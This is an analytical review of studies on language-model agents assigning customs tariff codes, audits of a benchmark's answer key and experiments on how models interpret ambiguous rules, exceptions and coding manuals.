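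Neither the agent nor Lan and colleagues applied the exception correctly. The agent reasoned that heading 3919 is typically for labels whose printing is incidental, but under the note, the importance of the printing doesn't matter for that heading. Lan and colleagues chose 3919, but they did so because they considered the printing incidental and thought the adhesive sheet gave the label its essential character.

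In these rulings, the tariff heading seems to depend on whether the stickers are flat self-adhesive shapes. CBP used 3919.90.5060 in *The tariff classification of printed self-adhesive vinyl stickers from Poland* (2025). It used subheading 4911.91 for foam-filled stickers in *Pressure Sensitive Puffy Stickers from Taiwan* (1990) and for a sheet of raised PVC and epoxy stickers in *The tariff classification of stickers from China* (2023). *The tariff classification of Assorted PVC and Foam Stickers from China* (2018) also uses 4911.91. *The tariff classification of printed stickers from China* (2002) gave one importer codes under both headings for three kinds of sticker.

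The agent cited four rulings for 4911.91. One of them, *The tariff classification of craft stickers from China and Taiwan* (2016), uses that subheading, but for 3D stickers built up from layers of plastic and paper. Another covers 3D cat stickers, according to the agent's summary. Neither ruling would establish the code for a flat sticker.

The listing does not mention a raised layer, so heading 3919 looks right. But the key's answer is subheading 3919.10, which covers self-adhesive plastic in rolls no wider than 20 cm, and the seller offers the stickers by the piece. Unless the product page showed a roll, the subheading should be 3919.90, as in the ruling on stickers from Poland. An agent that answered 3919.90.5060 would have been right on the listed facts, but exact-match scoring would have marked it wrong at six or more digits.

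### The gloves

The agent and the experts disagreed only about what the gloves were made of, not about the rules. The title describes the gloves as both "nitrile" and "latex", which are kinds of rubber, and the model name also includes "nitrile". The material field gives PVC, a plastic. The agent chose rubber, but added that PVC gloves would belong in 3926.20, the subheading in the answer key.

Lan and colleagues argue that a specific material field is more reliable than a marketing title. That may be a sensible rule of thumb for marketplace data, but the tariff contains no such rule. Sellers also fill in attribute fields carelessly, and this same listing classifies the gloves as "Oversleeve". Asking the seller could settle the matter.

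The agent did make one clear mistake by using an obsolete code. The current number for disposable rubber gloves is 4015.19.1110. Even if the gloves had been nitrile, the agent's answer would have been wrong at eight and ten digits.

This example, as published, does not involve silicone, although Lan and colleagues describe it in both versions of their paper as a case of mistaking silicone for rubber. That mistake would have been a real error about the rules, because a note to Chapter 40 defines synthetic rubber by measurable tests, including whether sulfur can vulcanize it and whether it survives stretching to three times its length, and CBP has found that silicone does not meet this definition. In the bracelet example, the agent correctly treated silicone as a plastic.

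Lan and colleagues do not explain how they chose these examples, so the four cases cannot show how often the answer key is wrong.

### An audit of 226 disagreements

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the answer key on a much larger scale, using their own system's results. The system's six-digit code matched the key for 406 of the 632 products, and they examined the other 226. They first had a language model other than the one in their system judge each case, giving it the Explanatory Notes and the relevant legal notes and telling it to rely on the rule text, not on comparisons with similar cases. A person trained in customs classification then confirmed or overrode the judgment and put the case in one of four groups.

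| Finding | Cases | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Rules better support the agent's code | 96 | 42.5% |
| Rules better support the answer key | 34 | 15.0% |
| Boundary case | 83 | 36.7% |
| Fault in the product data or the label | 13 | 5.8% |

In some of the 96 cases in the agent's favor, the key seems clearly wrong. The key classifies bulk, untreated human hair under heading 6704, with wigs, although heading 0501 covers unworked human hair. It classifies a zinc-alloy jewelry set with rhinestones under 7116.20, which is for articles of precious or semi-precious stones. Rhinestones are glass, so the set is imitation jewelry under Note 11 to Chapter 71. The key also puts a self-adhesive plastic screen film in heading 3926, although heading 3919 explicitly covers self-adhesive film. This is inconsistent with the experts' choice of 3919 for the PVC stickers.

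Other cases in this group depend on judgment. For a dog collar that works as a wireless fence, the audit's preferred code is 8526.91, for radio navigation equipment, on the grounds that the collar's main function is to find its position by GPS. A classifier could argue that the function is to keep a dog in a yard and that GPS is only the means.

The 34 cases in which the audit upheld the answer key include the PLA filament and a filter element for a car's air conditioning. The agent classified the filter as filter paper, under 4823.20, but the audit found that a finished element belongs in heading 8421, with filtering machinery. Zhang and colleagues found five recurring patterns in this group. The agent confused rhinestones with cubic zirconia and other synthetic or reconstructed stones, and watch cases with other watch parts. It gave material priority over form in Chapter 39, put parts under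 the wrong heading, and sometimes chose a residual heading over a specific one. Most of these rules and terms are fairly definite, so vague wording probably explains few of the agent's confirmed errors.

The 83 boundary cases include the motor speed controller, the washing machine control board and an HDMI cable. The cable could be a coaxial cable (8544.20) or another conductor fitted with connectors (8544.42), and according to Zhang and colleagues, practice differs between countries. A less convincing example is a halter-neck polyester bodysuit, which the key puts in 6211.43 and the agent in 6204.33. The audit describes the two headings as overlapping, but 6204.33 covers jackets and blazers, so the agent's code looks wrong.

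In the fourth group, the answer key gives a pair of denim jeans a code for knitted trousers, although denim is woven. It also classifies a printed polyester flag as printed matter, under 4911.91, which Zhang and colleagues consider inconsistent with a textile product. Their criticism may be too harsh, because CBP's 2014 decision on silicone bands mentions an earlier ruling that put polyester panels with company logos in heading 4911. The agent classified the flag under 6304.93, a subheading for furnishing articles.

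### Recalculating the score

Zhang and colleagues use the audit to correct their system's six-digit accuracy. They first count the 96 cases in the agent's favor and the 13 data faults as correct:

(406 + 96 + 13) ÷ 632 = 515 ÷ 632 = 81.5%

They then also count the 83 boundary cases:

(515 + 83) ÷ 632 = 598 ÷ 632 = 94.6%

These results do not match the paper's figures of about 85.8 and 96.2 percent. Those percentages would require about 542 and 608 correct answers, which is 27 and 10 more than the audit supports. The higher figure contradicts the audit because it allows only 24 errors, while the audit confirmed 34. Zhang and colleagues do not show their calculation.

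Counting the 13 data faults as correct is also generous, since a faulty listing or label does not make the agent's answer right. If those products are left out, the agent has 502 correct answers out of 619, or 81.1 percent, so the choice makes little difference.

### Weighing the audit against the key

The corrected score depends on a review by people who built the system and had an interest in the outcome. Several work for Chinese customs, which gives them relevant expertise but does not remove that interest. The human reviewer also saw the language model's judgment first and may have tended to accept it. The paper does not report how many judgments the reviewer changed. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary and say that, without a second expert's review, they are willing to defend only their lower figure.

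An audit limited to disagreements can raise a score but never lower it. The 406 matching answers count as correct unchecked, even though the agent and the experts could have made the same mistake. If 20 of those matches, about 5 percent, were wrong, the corrected score would fall from 81.5 to 78.3 percent.

The paper prints 26 of the 226 cases, and some of those entries are inconsistent. It lists a steel-wire filter basket and a bicycle padlock among the agent's errors. According to the printed codes, the agent chose 7326.20 for the basket and 8301.10 for the padlock, but the reasons beside them support those codes. Either the columns are reversed or the two cases are in the wrong group.

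The audit also treats replacement filters inconsistently. It classifies an activated-carbon cartridge as a part of a filtering machine (8421.99), but the car filter element as a complete filtering apparatus (8421.39). If the first view is right, the car filter may also be a part, in which case both the agent and the key were wrong about it. The audit has no group for items that both got wrong. The PVC stickers would also need such a group, since the agent chose the wrong heading and the key apparently has the wrong subheading.

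Lan and colleagues found disagreement on about one product in 63 in HSCodeComp's own quality check, but the audit rejects 96 labels, or 15.2 percent of the benchmark. At that rate, a random sample of 63 products would contain nine or ten bad labels, and the chance of finding no more than one would be below one in 2,000. Sampling luck is therefore an unlikely explanation for the difference.

However, the quality check and the audit measured different things. The quality check tested whether another expert would choose the same code, and experts who share a mistaken convention will agree. If they all believe function overrides form, for example, they will all put the diabetic bracelet in 3926.90. Lan and colleagues also do not say whether the senior expert could see the original answers. The low disagreement rate is good evidence that the experts were consistent, but much weaker evidence that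 they followed the legal notes.

The official sources for the bracelet and the stickers give the audit some support, because they point to errors in the key and come from neither research team, but they cannot confirm a rate of 15 percent. For a better estimate, independent classifiers would need to review a random sample that included products on which the agent and the key agreed, without knowing which codes came from the agent and which from the key.

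### Scoring against a single answer

If the audit is correct, there is also a limit to how much an agent can raise its score by applying the law better. Correcting all 34 confirmed errors would raise the system's published six-digit score only from 64.2 to 69.6 percent (440 of 632). To score higher, the system would have to reproduce the answer key's mistakes or its choices in boundary cases. Developers who tune an agent on this benchmark therefore risk teaching it the key's mistakes, such as not classifying bracelets as jewelry.

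Boundary cases lower scores even when the key contains no mistakes. Suppose a classifier always gives a defensible code. Let *b* be the share of products with more than one defensible code, and *q* the chance that the classifier picks the one in the key. Its expected score is then:

1 − *b*(1 − *q*)

If a quarter of the products are boundary cases, a classifier that makes no errors but picks the answer key's code in only half of those cases scores 87.5 percent. A second classifier that knows the law no better, but shares the experts' habits and so picks their code in 90 percent of those cases, scores 97.5 percent.

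The true value of *b* for HSCodeComp is unknown. The 83 boundary cases make up 13 percent of the products, but they include only those where the agent's code differed from the key. Others must be among the 406 matches. If the agent had picked the key's code in half of all boundary cases, there would be about 166 of them, or 26 percent of the benchmark. That share would be surprisingly high for a benchmark that excludes products on which the experts could not agree. The auditors may have been too generous, as with the bodysuit, or the experts may have agreed because they shared a convention.

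Shared habits may also have helped the human experts score 95.0 percent at ten digits. The audit covered a different agent and only six digits, so it is unclear how much of the experts' lead over the best agent these habits explain. Disputed labels affect rankings less when every agent loses points on the same products, but they can favor an agent that shares the experts' preferences.

A benchmark could instead accept any code on a list of defensible answers for each product, and record "cannot be determined" where the listing contradicts itself, as with the gloves. Experts would need to write those lists before seeing any agent's output. Language models give fluent reasons for wrong codes as well as right ones, and those reasons may persuade a reviewer to accept a code that no customs authority would.

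## Experiments on how language models interpret unclear rules

The tariff benchmarks and reviews of single decisions cannot show whether clearer wording would have prevented a mistake. The experiments that come closest use insurance policies, a retailer's return policy, invented statutes and rules for chatbots. Researchers keep the facts of a case fixed and vary the rule, the question or the instructions for interpreting the rule, or they give the same case to several models.

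These experiments reveal three different problems. An agent can give different codes when someone repeats or rephrases the same question. It can also make the same mistake every time. Finally, it can give a confident answer where the law is unsettled, for example by assigning the blend of green tea and roasted rice to one heading without noting that the wording also supports another. Repeating a question detects only inconsistent answers. Detecting a consistent mistake requires an authoritative answer for comparison, and detecting false confidence requires evidence that competent readers disagree.

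### Measuring disagreement

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, measured how far a group of readers splits over one rule and one case. They used Shannon entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For a yes-or-no question, with *p* as the share of readers who answer yes, it is:

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

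Suppose ten readers decide whether a soft-sided vinyl cooler is a "similar container" under the old version of heading 4202, which did not yet list insulated bags.

| Readings | Calculation | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 5 yes, 5 no | −0.5 log₂ 0.5 − 0.5 log₂ 0.5 | 1.00 |
| 9 yes, 1 no | −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 | 0.47 |
| 10 yes, 0 no | No disagreement | 0 |

The formula measures agreement, not correctness, so nine noes and one yes would also give 0.47. The Federal Circuit held in *SGI* that such coolers fell outside the heading, so the nine readers who said yes would have been wrong. Ten language models can also share a misreading because they learn from much of the same text, so their answers are not independent.

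He et al. had five open models from 2024 and 2025, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, judge whether chatbot responses in real conversations complied with each of 56 rules. The rules came from the principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in more than 85 percent of them.

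Every model received the same conversation, so missing facts cannot explain these disagreements. But some of the disagreement is probably about whether a rule applies at all, since it is hard to say how a cake recipe could indicate a desire to benefit humanity. Most tariff headings are far more concrete, so the rates do not apply to customs.

The researchers then kept the rules fixed and gave all five models the same instruction on how to interpret them. They tried 12 instructions, most adapted from legal canons, on the five rules that the models had disagreed about most. For each rule, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no instruction. Many of the instructions reduced disagreement about a rule on making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

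Without guidance, all five models tended to read rules broadly. If tariff agents also do this, which He and colleagues did not test, they will treat too many goods as "similar containers". In that case, an instruction to weigh the four purposes from *Otter* together might reduce both the disagreement and the error.

### Rewriting the rule

He and his colleagues also had a small language model rewrite five rules to reduce disagreement. This time a single model, Qwen2.5-32B, read the rules, applying each of the 12 instructions in turn. The table shows three of the rules, with average entropy over 5,000 conversations not used in the rewriting.

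| Original requirement | Revised requirement | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "discourage and oppose torture, slavery, cruelty" and degrading treatment | "not promote or condone" them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| "respect everyone's privacy, independence, reputation" and other rights | "not infringe upon" them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| "minimize overall threats to humanity" | "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.413 | 0.033 |

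An entropy of 0.413 is about what would result if one of the 12 readings differed from the rest in every conversation, and 0.033 is what would result if this happened in roughly one conversation in twelve. The model, the conversations and the instructions stayed the same, so the new wording must have caused the drop. This is the most direct evidence that wording alone can make a model's judgments diverge.

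The new wording can also change what a rule requires. The revised duty not to promote torture is weaker than the original duty to oppose it, and is easy to satisfy in nearly every conversation. An answer about spreadsheets, for example, satisfies it without opposing torture. Most of the seven people who reviewed the selected revisions nevertheless saw no substantial shift in meaning. He and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not guarantee the result the rulemaker intended. Shortening "similar containers" to "containers" in tariff heading 4202 would settle the dispute over vinyl coolers, but the heading would then also cover oil drums.

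### Rephrasing the question

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025), an expanded version of *Not ready for the bench*, kept each rule the same and varied the wording of the question. It used 138 short insurance disputes, such as whether a GPS device in a car counts as a car "accessory". Fifteen models, all from 2024 or earlier, answered each question in nine forms. Some forms reversed "yes or no" to "no or yes", and others added a negation or asked whether the model agreed with a statement.

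In all but nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute, the model gave both answers at least once across the nine forms of the question. That figure makes the best model, GPT-4, look worse than it was. GPT-4 gave the same judgment in all nine forms on only five disputes, but it did so in at least seven forms on 125. Several small models gave almost the same reply to everything, which guarantees a contradiction once the question contains "not". Some forms were also convoluted, such as asking whether the model disagreed that a person was not covered. Even without the four most disruptive forms, the model gave the same judgment every time in only a third of the combinations.

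The researchers compared the models with about 30 people per dispute. GPT-4's answers to the plainest question predicted the majority view 83 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for always answering "covered". The 83 percent figure depends on a cutoff that the researchers chose using the human answers.

Newer models have improved more in stability than in agreement with people. Purushothama and colleagues report that a 2026 follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider found GPT-5 fairly robust to rephrasing when it reasoned before answering, but its judgments still differed from people's.

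Judges do not perfectly predict ordinary usage either. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, the legal scholar Eric Martínez found that leading models predicted how people understand disputed legal terms about as well as judges who relied on canons and dictionaries. Agreement with the public is a weak standard for customs, though, because the tariff groups some goods in ways few people would expect, such as classing dog coats with saddlery.

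Language models can give different answers when asked the same legal question repeatedly. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme asked several models which party should win in 500 difficult legal questions, repeating each question 20 times. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6 percent of the questions and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4 percent. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, was less stable than Claude 3.5 but more stable than GPT-4o.

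A single different answer in 20 attempts counted as instability. A model with a 5 percent chance of switching sides on each attempt would fail this test 64 percent of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64). The questions also required a verdict on a whole dispute, so the instability could come from weighing facts as much as from reading rules. Errors that recur across runs seem to be the larger problem on tariff codes, where voting over repeated runs barely changed the score.

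### Nested exceptions

A model can misapply a rule consistently even when every word in it is clear. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". One set of 68 cases used an invented statute on certifying spacecraft. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of them correctly (89.7 percent). The researchers reran the seven failed cases ten times each, and in all 70 runs the model wrongly rejected an applicant who qualified.

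They then instructed the model to consider each exemption separately. Wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the model now approved 20 applicants who did not qualify, and its accuracy dropped to 64.7 percent. An instruction that corrects one misreading can therefore cause the opposite one.

By April, the model offered under the same name got only one case wrong (1.5 percent), though the provider had announced no new version. An accuracy figure for an agent is therefore of little use without a date. Simpson and colleagues wrote the cases and formalized the rules themselves. They work for Aethis, which sells a rule-checking engine as an alternative to language models, so they had an interest in finding failures, but they also reported that most of the failures had disappeared.

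The tariff has provisions with a similar structure, such as the note on human hair, which makes an exception for straining cloth. An agent that always classified the cloth in Chapter 67, with wigs, would be making a logical error that a sharper definition of "human hair" would not correct.

*RuleWeaver* (2026), a test of 11 models, includes a case in which a model reversed a condition and reached the opposite legal result. Unpaid fees earned interest unless an exception applied, and the only support for the exception was an email promising a future draft, which was not enough to trigger it. Such mistakes may now be uncommon when there is a single exception that is easy to see, but tariff agents usually have to find the exception first. *ContextAdapt* (2026), which tested documented exceptions to professional rules, found that models missed an applicable exception in 3.5 percent of the relevant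 responses and wrongly invoked one in 1.3 percent.

### Medical codes and sentencing rules

ICD-10-CM, the US list of more than 70,000 codes for diagnoses and injuries, is the rule system in these experiments most similar to the tariff. Like the HS, it has a hierarchy of categories, notes that include or exclude conditions, and requirements written far from the code they affect. Unlike a tariff classifier, a medical coder normally assigns several codes to one case.

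*Hybrid-Code v2* (2025) explains the two kinds of exclusion notes. "Excludes1" means that two codes should never appear together. "Excludes2" means that the code does not include a condition, but the coder may report both codes if the patient has both conditions. The Hybrid-Code system blocks Excludes1 pairs automatically and only warns about Excludes2 pairs. The tariff has no such labels, so an agent has to work out the effect of each exclusion from its wording.

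*Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding* (Yock, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested a problem similar to the tariff's unstated conditions. An injury often needs further codes for what caused it and where it happened. The guidelines require the code for the place, even if nothing in the doctor's notes would prompt a coder to look for it. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, coded 153 hospital discharge summaries using tools to search the official index, code list and guidelines.

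The researchers scored them with F1, which combines the share of submitted codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the agent submitted, and has a maximum of 1. Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 0.28 and 0.36 on the injury and cause codes, depending on how common the codes were. An older classifier that had learned from past coding decisions and never consulted the guidelines scored 0.44 on the common codes. Imitating past coders can apparently produce better scores than looking up the rules, at least when the answer key comes from the same hospital as the past decisions.

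Most of the missed codes, 66 to 86 percent depending on the type of code, had never appeared in any search result. Once an agent had found the right base code, it rarely chose the wrong final character. The wrong codes that agents submitted look more like errors of judgment, because the agents had first checked 74 to 95 percent of them against the official entry. Some of these codes may have been correct, since the hospital's own coding contains mistakes.

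Yock and colleagues also tested the effect of wording by deleting only the instruction that made external-cause codes mandatory, with the same tools and cases. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about the same as before. GPT-5.2's score fell from 0.32 to 0.09 on common codes but did not fall on rarer ones. The sample was small, and the confidence intervals for the two scores overlap slightly. Stating a hidden condition explicitly may therefore help some models a lot and others hardly at all.

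Exact-match scores make agents look much worse on such tasks. In *Tasks over Application Manuals*, Soni, Murtaza and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5 the ICD-10-CM manuals and 1,000 discharge summaries, with almost 13 codes per case on average. No setup produced the complete set of codes in more than 1 percent of cases. A model that got each of 13 codes right 70 percent of the time, independently, would also complete only about 1 percent of cases (0.7¹³ ≈ 0.01), so the result does not mean that GPT-5 misapplied nearly every rule.

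In the same study, GPT-5 calculated offense levels under the US federal sentencing guidelines, which turn the facts of a crime into a number. At best, it matched the answer key exactly in 15.5 percent of 200 cases, and its answers were off by two to three levels on average. The key used the level that one party, usually the prosecution, had proposed to the court. A defensible reading that favored the defendant would therefore count as an error, much like a defensible code that differs from the key in HSCodeComp.

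Soni and colleagues reviewed 50 failed runs from the two tasks. In 38 of them, the model took a wrong branch early or lost consistency between steps. They did not record whether unclear wording caused these errors.

*RuleArena* (2024), an earlier test, also requires models to combine many rules. The models calculate airline fares with baggage fees, work out income tax, and decide whether basketball player transactions comply with NBA rules. The fare and tax tasks have definite numerical answers, so a wrong total is more likely to come from choosing the wrong rule or miscalculating than from a vague term.

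### Lists and interpretive canons

One of the insurance disputes involves a list of examples like those found throughout the tariff. The policy covers a sudden "flow of water from an internal source, such as a burst pipe" or a faulty appliance. A sculptor fills an upstairs bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint damages her walls. GPT-4 strongly favored coverage, but only 17 percent of people did.

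GPT-4 may have read the list too broadly, since a bathtub is neither a pipe nor an appliance. But people may have objected because paint is not water, in which case the model missed an explicit condition and the list contributed little to the error. Changing the paint to water would show which explanation is right. Asking again without the examples would show what effect "such as" has.

*Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level* (2026) tested whether four models could recognize methods of interpretation in decisions of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. Their average F1 was highest for arguments from grammar, at 82.9 out of 100, and lowest for systematic interpretation, which reads a provision in light of the provisions around it, at 58.4. Tariff classification depends heavily on systematic interpretation, for example when the subheadings of heading 8536 show that the heading's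 bracketed list is incomplete. The benchmark tests whether models can recognize such arguments, not whether they can make them, and it does not single out canons for interpreting lists, such as ejusdem generis.

### Questions that the rules leave open

Some experiments use cases that have no single correct answer. *DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) uses 40 customer requests built around unclear passages in Amazon's return policy, such as the condition that an item be "unused". Four models, including GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, handled each request with ten simulated customers. The models could grant a refund, refuse it, offer something in between or pass the case to a person.

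The models often reached different outcomes on the same request. Each model's outcomes were more consistent with one another than with those of the other models, which suggests that each had a fairly settled reading of the policy. Extraverted and neurotic customers got better results than agreeable ones, although personality had no bearing on which outcomes the policy allowed.

Part of the measured disagreement may be noise, because the model that graded the conversations identified the type of outcome correctly only 56 percent of the time. The requests also contained about three ambiguities each, often a vague term together with an unclear "and" or "or", so the results cannot show which kind of ambiguity caused the disagreement.

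In other cases, models agree on how to read a rule when experts do not. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) compared how three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai bar exam questions. The grading regulation did not specify whether a missing key citation should cost points within a score band or move the answer to a lower band. The examiners split two to one between these readings, both of which were coherent. Twenty-two of the 26 models gave scores in or near the majority's range, and none consistently adopted the minority reading.

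*Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) found the same uniformity in models' answers to 25 questions about what is legally reasonable. The answers broadly followed those of people but varied less. Agreement among models is therefore weak evidence that a rule is clear, although disagreement is a useful sign that it is unclear.

The way a question is asked can also hide ambiguity in a rule. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that asking a model for the ordinary meaning of a term assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Asking for a single ten-digit code makes the same assumptions. An agent that can only return a code cannot tell the importer that two headings are defensible and that it would be worth requesting a ruling from customs.

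## Experiments that change how the rules are supplied

An agent can understand every rule it reads and still fail because it never received a note it needed. To test for this, researchers keep the products and the law the same and change how much of the law the agent sees, when it sees it, and in what form. If the agent's score rises when researchers supply the same rules in a different order, the wording cannot be the whole cause of the earlier errors.

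### Removing and adding rule texts

Lan and colleagues ran a simple version of this test on HSCodeComp, using GPT-5 throughout. They added or removed one source at a time and measured ten-digit accuracy. The table combines results from the ACL paper and the preprint. Its last column converts each change in accuracy into a number of products out of 632.

| Change | Agent | Before | After | Products |
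|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the tariff text | SmolAgents with pictures | 46.83% | 36.73% | −64 |
| Remove the CROSS rulings | SmolAgents with pictures | 46.83% | 46.53% | −2 |
| Add expert decision rules | SmolAgents with pictures | 46.83% | 43.83% | −19 |
| Add expert decision rules | AWorld | 41.30% | 42.95% | +10 |
| Add expert decision rules | WebSailor | 35.44% | 35.34% | −1 |
| Let the agent open web pages | SmolAgents, text only | 42.72% | 42.09% | −4 |

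Only removing the tariff text lowers the score by clearly more than chance could explain. The best agent's 95 percent confidence interval runs from 42.9 to 50.7 percent, which does not overlap with the interval of about 33.0 to 40.5 percent for a score of 36.73 percent.

However, the tariff text contains the list of valid codes as well as the headings and notes. Lan and colleagues explain that an agent without it relies on memory and gives outdated or invented codes. They published results for this test only at ten digits. At six digits, all the tools together added only about two points to GPT-5's score, so the tariff text probably adds little there. Most of the ten-point loss is therefore probably in the national digits, where the agent mainly has to know which codes exist. Removing the notes but keeping the code list would show how much the notes contribute.

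The paper gives conflicting figures for the effect of removing the rulings. In the main text, accuracy falls by 0.30 points, or two products, but in an appendix it falls by 4.61 points, or 29 products. The appendix table also labels the 43.83 percent version, which includes the decision rules, as the full framework. Compared with that baseline, removing the rulings would have raised accuracy. The smaller loss is more plausible, since the benchmark's own experts rarely found a ruling on a comparable product. A small loss would mean only that few of these products have a relevant ruling, and rulings could still help interpret words like "similar".

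### The experts' decision rules

Lan and colleagues conclude that decision rules lower performance, but the evidence is mixed. SmolAgents scored 43.83 percent with the rules, which is within its interval without them. AWorld scored higher with the rules, but still within its original interval of 37.5 to 45.1 percent. The table in the ACL version omits the AWorld result and shows only the two agents whose scores fell.

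Checking whether the confidence intervals overlap can miss real differences here, because both versions of an agent classified the same products. A net loss of 19 correct classifications would be statistically significant if fewer than about 94 products had switched between right and wrong. The paper does not report how many switched. Adding pictures to GPT-5 without tools changed the result for about 80 products, so the drop for SmolAgents could be real.

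The decision rules also loosely restate the General Rules of Interpretation (GRI). Their Rule 1 describes headings as "4/6-digit HS codes", although GRI 1 compares only four-digit headings. An agent that followed the experts' version could go straight to subheading 3907.70 for PLA filament, because that subheading names the material. Their Rule 2 classifies a plastic cup with a metal base by its original material, whereas GRI 2(b) refers goods of more than one material to GRI 3.

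The experts' Rule 3 also uses essential character to choose between conflicting headings for any product, and defines it by "main material, function, or use". The actual GRI 3(b) applies only to mixtures, composite goods and retail sets. Under the looser version, an agent could classify the silicone diabetic bracelet by its medical function, as the answer key appears to do. The experiment therefore does not show how agents perform with the actual GRI.

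Lan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a GPS dog collar, but their account contradicts itself. In the summary, the correct subheading is 8526.91, which the agent chose without the decision rules, and it chose 8543.70 with them. The analysis that follows swaps the codes, so that 8543 is correct and the agent chose it without the rules and 8526 with them. Zhang and colleagues list 8543.70 as the answer key's code for this product. If they are right, and the summary records the agent's two answers correctly, the rules helped.

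### Checking exclusions at each level

An agent given more text may still fail to apply the right passage. HSGraphAgent, which Xia and colleagues built on a graph of the tariff, presents each exclusion only when the agent reaches the category to which that exclusion applies.

The system alternates between two prompts. The Select prompt gives the model the product description, the path so far and a short summary of each category one level down. The model must choose one of these categories or, as a last resort, go back a level. The Redirect prompt then lists the exclusion rules attached to the chosen category, with the condition and destination of each. If the description clearly meets a condition, the model chooses that rule's destination. Otherwise it answers "none" and continues to the next level down.

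Suppose the product is tinned sturgeon caviar. A successful run could look like this:

| Prompt | Current category | Options | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | Top of the tariff | All sections | Section I, animal products |
| Redirect | Section I | The section's exclusions | None |
| Select | Section I | Chapters 1 to 5 | Chapter 3, fish |
| Redirect | Chapter 3 | Caviar goes to Chapter 16 | Chapter 16 |
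| Select | Chapter 16 | The chapter's headings | 1604, prepared fish and caviar |
| Select | Heading 1604 | The heading's subheadings | 1604.31, caviar |

The model makes a reasonable mistake at Chapter 3, and the exclusion corrects it before the agent looks for a fish heading. The loop finds the exclusion, but the product facts still have to come from the description. If the description read only "tinned sturgeon product", the model could not tell whether the rule applied.

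This method suits exclusions better than definitions. PLA filament falls outside heading 3907 because it is not in a primary form. The notes to Chapter 39 contain no exclusion that redirects it from 3907 to heading 3916. The system gives the agent summaries in place of the tariff text, so to avoid classifying the filament under 3907, the agent needs a summary of that heading that mentions primary forms.

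### Measuring the effect of redirection

Xia and colleagues tested the system on 450 products at the six-digit level. The table shows the share of all products classified correctly with DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model.

| Method | 2 digits | 4 digits | 6 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 0.934 | 0.802 | 0.489 |
| Best retrieval method | 0.907 | 0.833 | 0.722 |
| Full graph system | 0.965 | 0.940 | 0.902 |
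| Graph without redirection | 0.776 | 0.729 | 0.669 |
| Graph without summaries | 0.831 | 0.747 | 0.698 |

The retrieval method searched for relevant passages of tariff text and gave them to the model. The full graph system scored 18 points higher at the six-digit level, a difference far too large to be due to chance with 450 products.

Removing redirection lowered the six-digit score by 23.3 points. This drop more likely comes from working down the tariff one level at a time than from missed exclusions, because an agent that chooses the wrong section cannot reach the right chapter unless something redirects it. The model alone found the right chapter for 93.4 percent of products, compared with 77.6 percent for the version without redirection, so the model evidently did not need exclusion rules to find the chapter for most products.

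Redirection therefore seems largely to repair errors that the step-by-step search creates. Of the 23.3 points, 18.9 were already lost at the chapter level. Among products in the right chapter, the version without redirection found the right subheading for 86 percent (0.669 ÷ 0.776), and the full system for 93 percent (0.902 ÷ 0.965). This difference is much smaller, though it may still reflect useful exclusions at the heading level.

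The Redirect prompt also gives the model a second look at its choice and a few alternative destinations, which could help even if the rules were badly worded. A better comparison would offer the same second look and alternatives without the exclusion conditions. Another would add the conditions to the retrieval method, which already finds the chapter reliably.

The test products also limit what the scores can show. Xia and colleagues built both test sets and checked the answers against official definitions, but do not say how they chose the 450 products. The descriptions usually include material, use and processing, so missing facts should cause fewer errors than in marketplace listings. A score of 90.2 percent on these products is not comparable with scores on HSCodeComp.

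Their other test set has one short description for each of 1,231 headings. The graph system raised DeepSeek-V3.2's four-digit accuracy there from 91.8 percent with retrieval to 96.9 percent. Two weaker models did worse with the graph than with retrieval. GPT-OSS-120B fell from 88.5 to 81.8 percent, and Qwen2.5-32B from 88.2 to 85.9 percent. Both still gained from the graph at six digits on the 450 products. A long series of choices gives a weaker model more chances to make a mistake, and the exclusions may not help enough to offset this when the target is only a heading.

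The system also took longer, about 25 seconds per product on the 450 products compared with 9 seconds for retrieval, and processed about seven times as much text. For an importer with a large duty at stake, the extra time and processing would be trivial.

### Loading the notes after a first shortlist

Zhang and colleagues instead compare several headings side by side. Before it receives a product to classify, their system sorts the section and chapter notes into three types of clause. Inclusion clauses put named goods in a chapter, exclusion clauses assign goods elsewhere, and priority clauses determine which category prevails when several are possible. An index links each heading to the notes that apply to it.

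The six stages run in a fixed order. A search that matches both words and meaning finds candidate headings, and the model shortlists about ten of them before the fourth stage loads their notes. The model can then demote a heading because of a single exclusion, even if the heading's own words fit the product well. For the all-plastic umbrella, heading 3926 might rank first initially, but Note 2 to Chapter 39 would move it below Chapter 66. This works only if an umbrella heading is already on the shortlist, because this system, unlike HSGraphAgent, cannot jump to the destination of an exclusion.

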